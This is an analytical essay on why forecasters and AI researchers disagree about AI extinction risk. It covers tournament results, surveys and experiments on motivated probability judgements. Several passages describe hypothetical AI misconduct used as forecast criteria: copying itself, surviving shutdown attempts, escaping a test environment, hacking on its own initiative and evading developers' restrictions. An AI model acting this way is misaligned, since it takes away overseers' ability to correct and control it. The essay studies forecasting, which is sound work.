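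Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether extinction or survival would require many things to happen. The sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants tended to think that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each side lists four steps and gives each a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The sceptic multiplies them and gets a 13% chance of extinction. The same calculation gives the concerned participant a 13% chance of survival, and so an 87% chance of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the argument that many things must go right came first in the concerned group's list of its own reasons but was missing from the sceptics' version of that list.

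The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as smarter-than-human AI. Another reader suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from how the groups think in general, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has no precedent to cite and has to offer a theory. Either way, these are disagreements in belief, and they are hard to settle because they affect how each group weighs new evidence.

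### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The researchers asked about AI causing extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI reducing average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group's median probability that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. These are the medians for each part of that time (they don't add up to the totals, because medians generally don't):

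| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Several sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, or that nobody would deploy the most powerful systems widely.

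So the disagreement is partly about timing and partly about which bad outcomes are likely, which the broad question obscures. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. But the sceptics gave a higher median probability that people would misuse AI so badly that average well-being collapsed, at 4% compared with the concerned group's 2%.

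The gap also isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. These are closer in relative terms than 20% and 0.12%, but still far apart.

The difference in timing could matter a great deal for policy. If the danger lies mostly after 2200, a halt now would sacrifice as much as if the danger were near, but later generations could prevent most of the harm themselves. Two people could therefore agree on the thousand-year risk, care equally about the future and still recommend opposite policies today.

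### Forecasts without decisions

The participants made forecasts but didn't choose between policies or say how much harm from a delay they would accept. The study therefore can't show whether someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% would favor different actions.

One question was about an enforced international agreement to stop advancing AI's capabilities for at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if this happened by 2030 and about 22% if it didn't. The median sceptic put it at 0.09% and 0.10%. If the pause itself caused these differences, a concerned participant should support it as long as a catastrophe would be more than about 8 times as bad as the pause, and a sceptic only if it would be more than 10,000 times as bad.

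But the differences probably reflect more than the effect of the pause. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants also considered what else would probably be true if each event happened. Governments that agreed to stop AI research together would probably also be taking other precautions, or something might have frightened them into the agreement. We therefore can't infer from the figures how much risk the participants thought a pause would remove.

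Some sceptics' comments suggest that their attitudes were closer to the concerned group's than their forecasts were. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. On that view, the two groups could disagree widely about the risk and still want similar policies. But these were passing remarks in a discussion about forecasting, and nobody asked these sceptics what they would give up to reduce the risk.

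The forecasts about cruxes may also be unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%. They expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to GPT-4. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, so the 5% could be too low or too high. The forecasts also came from only 22 people, whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed.

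### What happened as the facts came in

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had expected, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

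The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki puts the average probability given to AI results that later occurred at 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. These averages leave out predicted progress that never happened, so they favour whoever expected more progress.

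These results count against the sceptics' belief that AI would develop slowly, which was one of their reasons for giving low estimates, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic was slightly more confident than the median concerned participant that AI would make certain advances in coding and mathematics by 2030, but the sceptics didn't think such advances would make a catastrophe much more likely. A superforecaster who admits being wrong about the Olympiad could therefore keep the same p(doom) without being inconsistent.

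Evaluations and incidents bear more directly on the question about dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to say how much. The question requires evaluators to find that AI can copy itself to new machines, pay for them and survive a serious attempt to shut it down. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and got into outside computers would provide evidence that AI can evade control, but that alone wouldn't show that the agent had all three abilities. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the detailed criteria are also uneven. The reader thought one of them would take a team of human engineers to meet for a leading model that depends on specialised hardware.

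Another question on the list fits incidents better: whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable one of their own AI systems, built at a cost of at least $10 million, because it had sought power. Examples include hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrict it. If this happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The concerned group's median would be 30% if it happened and 18% if it didn't. A serious incident could therefore make both sides more worried and leave them further apart in percentage points.

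The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes how forecasters still drew different conclusions from the same event, Anthropic's decision to hold back a model called Mythos. Some took this as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases soon. Others thought that if companies restrained themselves, governments wouldn't need to act.

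### How forecasts moved by 2026

Those forecasters belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute set up in 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a 10-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10.

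The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. This is some evidence that facts bring forecasters closer together, and the gap narrowed faster over these nine months than the eight weeks of argument in 2023 might have suggested. But 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The question was also about AI's importance rather than its risk, and an optimist and a pessimist can both think AI will matter as much as electricity.

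On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups may still underestimate the pace of progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 rose from one and a half hours when the survey opened to about three and a half, but METR measured a preview of Mythos at just over three hours before the survey closed.

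The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
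| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of progress therefore makes a fivefold difference to the risk by 2100. It should be fairly clear by 2030 which scenario is closer to the truth, and that could narrow some disagreements considerably. Someone who says 2% because she expects slow progress and someone who says 10% because he expects rapid progress may disagree about nothing else. But a fivefold difference is small next to the gap in the 2023 study, where the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Even under rapid progress, the forecasters disagreed about whether early disasters would lead governments to act in time.

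Superforecasters sometimes give higher risk estimates than experts. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and members of the public gave 35%. The large gaps between experts and superforecasters in the earlier studies were on questions about far worse events.

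The figures of 2% and 10% lie between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, but they don't show that the two sides have moved closer together, because the two studies asked different people about different outcomes. The LEAP survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If an AI system released a virus that killed a billion people, that would count as a catastrophe in the LEAP survey, but it would count in the 2023 study only if humanity never recovered. The same person could therefore consistently give 10% in the LEAP survey and 0.1% in the 2023 study.

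## Whether risk estimates predict policy views in surveys

The forecasters in the 2023 study estimated risks but did not have to choose a policy. In a survey, each respondent can do both, so researchers can check whether people with higher risk estimates also want more caution. But it is not obvious what a strong or weak link would mean.

Suppose a survey asks four people how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether they want to slow AI development. All four think a slowdown would halve the risk. The table gives their answers in three imaginary cases. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two answers do not tend to rise or fall together.

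| Stated risk | Everyone has the same action threshold | Thresholds differ | People choose a policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | continue | slow down | continue |
| 6% | continue | continue | continue |
| 20% | slow down | continue | slow down |
| 40% | slow down | slow down | slow down |
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

In the first case, everyone wants a slowdown if it would cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points, so the two people with the highest estimates want one. In the second, the four people have thresholds of 0.5, 5, 15 and 15 points. The person who estimates the risk at 2% wants a slowdown that would cut it by one point, while the person who estimates it at 20% opposes one that would cut it by ten, and the correlation is weak. In the third, each person picks a side and then gives a risk estimate that supports it. The answers are identical to those in the first case,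 so a strong correlation could mean either that estimates shape policy views or that policy views shape estimates.

A weak correlation between risk estimates and policy views could mean that people differ in how much risk they think justifies action, but it could also have other causes. Some people may, like Eve, doubt that a slowdown would reduce the risk at all. Others may give estimates without thinking carefully about them.

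### Experts who want AGI soon and experts who never want it

Field asked the 111 experts to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but did not ask them for a probability. The survey also asked when humanity should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. This was the closest it came to asking about policy. Field reports that the link between experts' answers to this question and how seriously they took the risk was one of the strongest in the data.

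So among these experts, concern and caution go together, but this is partly because of how the questions are worded. Someone who calls the risks "overstated" is judging how much attention they deserve as well as how likely they are. Another statement, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast with a view about what is worth worrying about. Part of the correlation may therefore be between two attitudes rather than between a belief and an attitude.

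About 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which was the statement with the most support. But 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have accepted both statements. The two are compatible, since a person who puts the risk at 2% can think that researchers should work on it and that Yampolskiy exaggerates it. We therefore can't infer much about what policy someone wants from their agreement that researchers should be concerned.

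Field also asked the experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but that figure counts only those who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

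Experts who knew the term less well were more likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation between familiarity and that answer was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A second term, scalable oversight, refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

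Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research and would shrink if people read it. That may be right, but the correlation of −0.23 would look the same if worried people were more likely to read about AI safety. It could also come from who was in the sample. Safety researchers made up about 9% of it, and most of them had taken part in a single fellowship in Cambridge. Such a fellowship attracts people who are already worried and teaches them the vocabulary. This group could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

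Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly assigning each expert one of four short texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because one short text is a poor substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Some experts also seem to have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Most didn't recognise the term, but about half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what it means.

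### Researchers' estimates and their preferred pace

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the largest series of surveys on the subject. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main figures from the 2024 survey.

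The surveys ask for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Since 2023, they have also asked respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
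| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Most optimistic with slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Most optimistic with the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic with faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 72% |

The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, while the share preferring slower progress did not change. This is weak evidence that estimates hardly affect policy views, because opinion about the risk probably changed little, and so there is no reason to expect a large change in the preferred pace. The mean rose by only about two points, and since people tend to answer with round numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median. The share choosing "much slower" did rise, from 5% to 9%.

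In earlier editions, views on what to do changed while the typical risk estimate stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted safety research to get more priority rose from 49% to 68%, but the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in both years. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Perhaps researchers became more cautious because they expected less benefit from AI, or because they had started to worry about lesser harms. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

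In 2024, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 34% preferred slower progress. These totals don't show how any one person answered both questions, but at least a third of the researchers who saw a risk of 10% or more must not have preferred slower progress, because too few people chose it to include them all. This assumes that the people who answered each question were similar, since some skipped questions. If the two answers were unrelated, two thirds of the researchers who saw that much risk would not have preferred slower progress. The correlation between the answers could be as high as 0.70, or it could be zero or negative, without changing the totals.

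Some researchers who see a 10% risk may not prefer slower progress because they think the benefits are worth the risk, as Carla does, and others may share Eve's doubt that slowing down would help. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, 64% of surveyed researchers gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

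The question about pace is also only partly about policy. Respondents choose the pace that would make them most optimistic, which is partly a forecast. They are also told to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally, which removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful developers would take the lead. A researcher could choose "somewhat slower" and still oppose every slowdown that a government might attempt.

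The answers also don't represent everyone who builds AI. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

A smaller survey, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, asked 103 AI researchers more directly about slowing down. According to Playtech.ro's summary, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more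 than half of the researchers in a survey favoured "slowing or stopping" development. If this is the same survey, the difference is presumably people who want to stop altogether. The 64% figure is also weak evidence of how high researchers think the risk is, since they could call a risk of 1% or of 50% "plausible".

### An evening at Harvard

If risk estimates drive policy views, an event that raises people's estimates should also make them want more action on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens everyone's life. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the survey both before and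 after the event.

The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. These figures don't show that a large change in belief had almost no effect on what people wanted, because both are misleading when taken at face value.

The audience chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The 50% and 70% figures are the midpoints of those ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose by about 6 points.

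Agreement could have risen by only 7 points, because all but about six of the 89 people agreed at the start. The share who agreed *strongly* had more room to rise. It went from 73% to 85%, an increase of about 11 people, which is roughly in keeping with the modest rise in the estimates. Kestin and Soares report only audience-wide changes, so it isn't clear whether the people who became more worried were the ones who began to agree strongly.

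The audience was also self-selected. People who think AI risk is nonsense are unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk the median attendee's risk estimate was ten times the median AI researcher's in 2023. (The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.) A survey with hardly any sceptics can't show how sceptics and worried people differ over policy. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to sound more worried after listening to Soares, though the survey was anonymous.

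Even in a more varied audience, the statement about priorities would separate people poorly. It comes from a 2023 open letter signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a sacrifice or a particular policy, so someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign it as readily as someone with a p(doom) of 70%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

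The Harvard results also complicate Field's finding about familiarity. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher ones. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Perhaps the experts' estimates already took the arguments into account. Ten experts are too few to show much, but in this audience greater knowledge did not go with greater worry.

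### What the public fears and what it wants done

Polls find that fear of AI and support for regulating it are both widespread among Americans. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a separate poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI development.

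Different people answered these polls, so no one can calculate a correlation from them. But if both polls represent the public fairly well, at least 30% of Americans want AI regulated or slowed but don't think it is likely to destroy humanity. Some may think extinction is worth preventing even if it is unlikely. Others may want rules because of jobs, fraud or fake videos, and would still want them if AI posed no risk of extinction.

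"Regulating or slowing" also covers policies that have little in common. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to shut down the largest data centres can both say yes. The AI Policy Institute asked a more informative question, which mentioned a possible drawback: should American companies pace their development if China doesn't agree to a common speed? 65% said they should. That is still a majority, but 18 points smaller, which suggests that some support for caution depends on what people think they would have to give up.

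SmarterArticles asks why people who expect disaster carry on as usual. Using a chatbot is weak evidence of what someone believes about the risk. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and one person who stopped would lose that help without changing the risk. Even someone who puts the chance of disaster at 50% could therefore reasonably keep using a chatbot while voting to ban more powerful systems.

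## Whether preferences and group loyalty change stated probabilities

Surveys don't show whether worrying about AI makes people want caution or wanting caution makes them worry. Experiments can help answer this by changing what people want while keeping the evidence the same. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments on illness, accidents, climate change and American party politics.

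In standard decision theory, how bad an outcome would be has no effect on how likely it is. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider both the chance of rain and how much she would mind getting wet, but wearing her best coat doesn't make rain more likely. If people let how bad an outcome would be affect how likely they judge it to be, two people's p(doom) figures may differ partly because they care about different things, even if they appear to disagree only about the risk.

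### A slight chance of skin cancer

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number they would put on phrases such as "slight chance" when a doctor used them. The answers depended on both how common and how severe the illness was. For example, according to Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, most people took a slight chance of gastric disturbances to mean a higher probability than a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally prone to both gave the higher number to skin cancer.

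Weber's explanation is that people lean towards the higher figure to guard against the much more harmful mistake. A patient who underestimates the chance of cancer may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has some unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved.

She thinks people do the same when they judge what something is worth. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner, participants saw several estimates of a used car's value and had to judge its true value on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with a vintage Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle values at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might give his figure a weight of 0.7, which makes the average $2,150. She then moves away from the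 average by a quarter of the $500 gap, in whichever direction protects her:

- If she is buying, her estimate is $2,150 − 0.25 × $500 = $2,025.
- If she is selling, it is $2,150 + 0.25 × $500 = $2,275.

Suppose two people hear one expert put the risk from AI at 20% and another put it at 2%, and trust both experts equally. The average is 11%. One person dreads false reassurance and moves up from the average by a quarter of the gap between the estimates, to 15.5%. The other dreads a needless halt to AI development and moves down by the same amount, to 6.5%. The first person's figure is more than twice the second's, although they have the same evidence and the same trust in its sources.

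Phrases like "slight chance" are a poor way to test this, however, because people also use them to be polite. A doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news that she thinks is nearly certain, and a patient who knows this will read "possibly" as a higher probability when the illness is serious. He is interpreting her politeness correctly, and his own beliefs needn't be biased. A cleaner test would show people the probability without using words.

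### Poisoned apples

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) ran such a test in *Estimating the probability of negative events*. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the details and adds some experiments. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. There were too many to count, so people had to estimate. In the first experiment, they saw three grids, with yellow cells making up less than 5% of one, half of another and more than 90% of the third.

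Some participants read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous apples and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard. Others read that the apples on the yellow trees were sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would pick from a yellow tree if she chose at random. Both groups saw identical grids, so the correct answer was the same.

The people who had read about poison gave higher estimates. Harris found the same result when he repeated the experiment exactly and when he used different colours and proportions. The effect was small. His published statistics imply that reading about poison raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each of the others.

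Harris then tried a different story, and the effect disappeared. A bomber is running out of fuel and must drop its bomb, which will land either in a river or on the ground beside it. Participants gave much the same estimates whether the ground was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris suspected that this was because nobody in the story could do anything about the bomb, whereas the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. Neither kind of error does any harm if no decision depends on the estimate.

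To check, he repeated the orchard experiment with poisonous apples in both versions. One group read that the farmer had tried everything and could not keep his daughter away. The other read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average. In a final experiment, about debris falling from military aircraft, danger to a populated town raised estimates when the air force had asked for the estimate but not when it had no other airspace to use. This evidence is weaker, because the standard test for whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant.

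These results count against the simpler idea that people think an outcome is likely because they fear it, since a child's death is just as frightening whether or not the farmer can build a fence. Harris also ran four experiments with good outcomes and found no sign that people thought them more likely because they were good.

It is harder to tell whether participants really believed their higher estimates. Harris thinks they probably did, and cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Pairs of people, each with a secret price limit, haggled over a used truck and privately wrote down a guess at the other's limit. Their guesses were too optimistic, even though the other person never saw them and exaggerating would have gained them nothing. When the real limits were revealed, some still believed their guesses and decided the other person was lying.

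### Guarding against the costlier error about AI

As in the orchard example, a p(doom) estimate concerns a terrible outcome, the evidence leaves room for judgement, and people often give the figure to influence a decision. On Weber's account, we should therefore expect some of them to lean towards the figure that protects them from the mistake they fear more. Ann, who thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a delay, would lean upwards. Carla, who is hoping for a cure, might lean downwards. Eve thinks that nothing done during a delay would help, so she has no reason to adjust her 90% in either direction when someone asks her about the delay.

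Overstating a probability to be on the safe side makes sense for someone who gives only a number and knows that others will act on it without considering how bad a mistake would be. It causes trouble if she then compares that number with her own threshold for action, because the threshold already reflects how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose Ann's threshold for supporting a delay is a 1 percentage point cut in risk, and her evidence suggests a cut of 0.8 points. She should oppose the delay. If she calls the cut 1.2 points to be safe, she will support it, because she has counted the badness of a catastrophe both in her threshold and in her estimate.

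Writers on AI safety have long used the example of a toll bridge to show that caution can push an estimate down or up. A cautious accountant forecasting the bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing it assumes ten times the expected traffic. Both assumptions are sensible for their purpose, but neither is a prediction of the actual traffic. Similarly, one person may choose a low p(doom) to avoid making a wild claim, while another chooses a high one to avoid gambling with everyone's lives, and both may call their figures "conservative".

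The orchard experiments don't show how large this effect is for p(doom). A shift of 3 to 5 percentage points would barely change an estimate of 50%, but it would multiply an estimate of 0.1% many times over. Harris's participants answered in steps of 5 percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could not report that. Even in the sour-apple version, people who saw a grid with fewer than 5% yellow cells put the chance at 13% on average. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to very small probabilities. The evidence about AI is also much vaguer than a coloured grid, which gives people more room to shade their estimates up or down.

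### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike what others propose to do about it. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one study, participants read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. For some participants, the text then recommended government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and for others it recommended free-market remedies, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

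Campbell summed up the idea in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The study on crime found the same tendency among liberals. According to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), liberals were more concerned about violence by intruders after reading that gun control would reduce it than after reading that gun control would increase it.

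The crime study is weaker evidence about probabilities than the climate study, because concern about intruders mixes a belief with an attitude. Field's statement that AI risks are "overstated" did the same. Whether temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees is purely a question of fact, so if a remedy changes people's answers, it has changed what they believe, or at least what they say they believe.

Campbell argues that a proposed remedy should logically have no influence on whether someone believes in the problem. The remedy itself isn't evidence about the problem, but it can be evidence about the person proposing it. A Republican who reads a climate forecast alongside a call for new taxes may suspect that the writer already wanted the taxes and chose the forecast to justify them. She would then trust the forecast less because she doubts its source, which may be reasonable. The 33-point difference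 could reflect both this distrust and wishful disbelief.

The best-known remedies for AI risk are a halt to AI development, an international treaty and strict government control of the most advanced systems. People who distrust governments have reason to dislike all of these. Some may resist the claim that AI could kill everyone because accepting it seems to commit them to supporting a world authority over computing. Campbell and Kay's results also suggest that people who already want to restrain technology companies, perhaps because of jobs or copyright, would find the danger easier to believe in because they welcome the proposed remedies.

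If dislike of the remedy accounts for much of the scepticism about AI risk, proposing a different remedy might reduce the disagreement without any new evidence about AI. A sceptic who has heard about the danger only from people who want a halt might give a higher estimate after hearing about it from someone who wants companies to carry more insurance. But hearing about a remedy can also be a good reason to change an estimate. Someone who hears that a treaty is likely and thinks it would work should lower her p(doom). An experimenter studying solution aversion would therefore have to ask how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody adopted the remedy.

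### Answering as a member of a group

In the experiments so far, people leaned towards an answer because of what might happen to the orchard, the economy or the country, but they may also do so because of what might happen to them socially. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters, Wittlin and colleagues (2012) asked about 1,500 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested how much science the participants knew and how well they reasoned with numbers, and asked about their cultural outlook. Some participants favoured traditional authority and wanted society to leave individuals alone, while others favoured equality and collective responsibility.

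Among people who favoured equality, those who knew more science were more worried about climate change, while among people who favoured traditional authority they were less worried. The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the highest scorers. If they disagreed because they didn't understand the science, they should have been closer together at higher scores.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with a theory known as cultural cognition, which is based on what each person has to gain or lose. One citizen's opinion about climate change makes no noticeable difference to the climate, so she loses nothing by being wrong. But if everyone around her holds the opposite opinion, she may lose friends or standing at work by expressing hers. So it is in her interest to believe what her group believes, and if she is good at reasoning, she will be good at finding arguments for it.

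It seems to apply to most people's p(doom) too. A student who raises her estimate from 2% to 20% will not change what any government or company does, but she may find it easier to make friends in an AI safety group, or harder to make them at a start-up. This complements Harris's finding that people in his experiments guarded against the more harmful error when someone was going to act on their answer. A government adviser is in that position. Nobody is going to act on a bystander's answer, so she loses nothing by basing it on loyalty.

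But Kahan and colleagues measured people's outlook and knowledge without changing either, so loyalty isn't the only possible explanation. Knowledgeable people in each group may have read more of what their own side publishes. Harris mentions a similar case in which Israeli football fans overestimated their own team's chances even when they were betting money and had good reason to be objective. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu suggested that such fans may be making "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence", because they know more about their own team's strengths. Someone who learned about AI mainly from safety researchers and someone who learned about it mainly from engineers preparing to launch a product could likewise reach very different estimates, even if neither cared what their friends think.

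Group membership can change people's predictions even if the group is new and means little to them. In a study that Harris discusses, Price (2000) divided participants into two teams and asked them to estimate the chance that a member of one team would throw a dart closer to the bullseye than a member of the other. Each team's estimates favoured its own side. Harris doesn't think this shows that people generally believe what they wish were true, because the participants may only have been protecting their team's image.

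### Paying for correct answers

The darts players may have believed their predictions, or they may have been expressing support. Researchers can separate the two by paying people for being right. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans questions to which each party would prefer a different answer, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. They paid some participants, chosen at random, a small amount for each correct answer, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. In a second experiment, some participants could also earn a smaller amount by admitting that they didn't know, and the gap fell by about 80%.

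These results suggest that much of the gap was expressive responding. A Republican who said that unemployment had risen under a Democratic president was partly expressing her opinion of the president. The effect of paying for "don't know" responses also suggests that many people had no real belief and gave the answer that favored their party. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) also found in *You Cannot be Serious* that paying for accuracy reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy.

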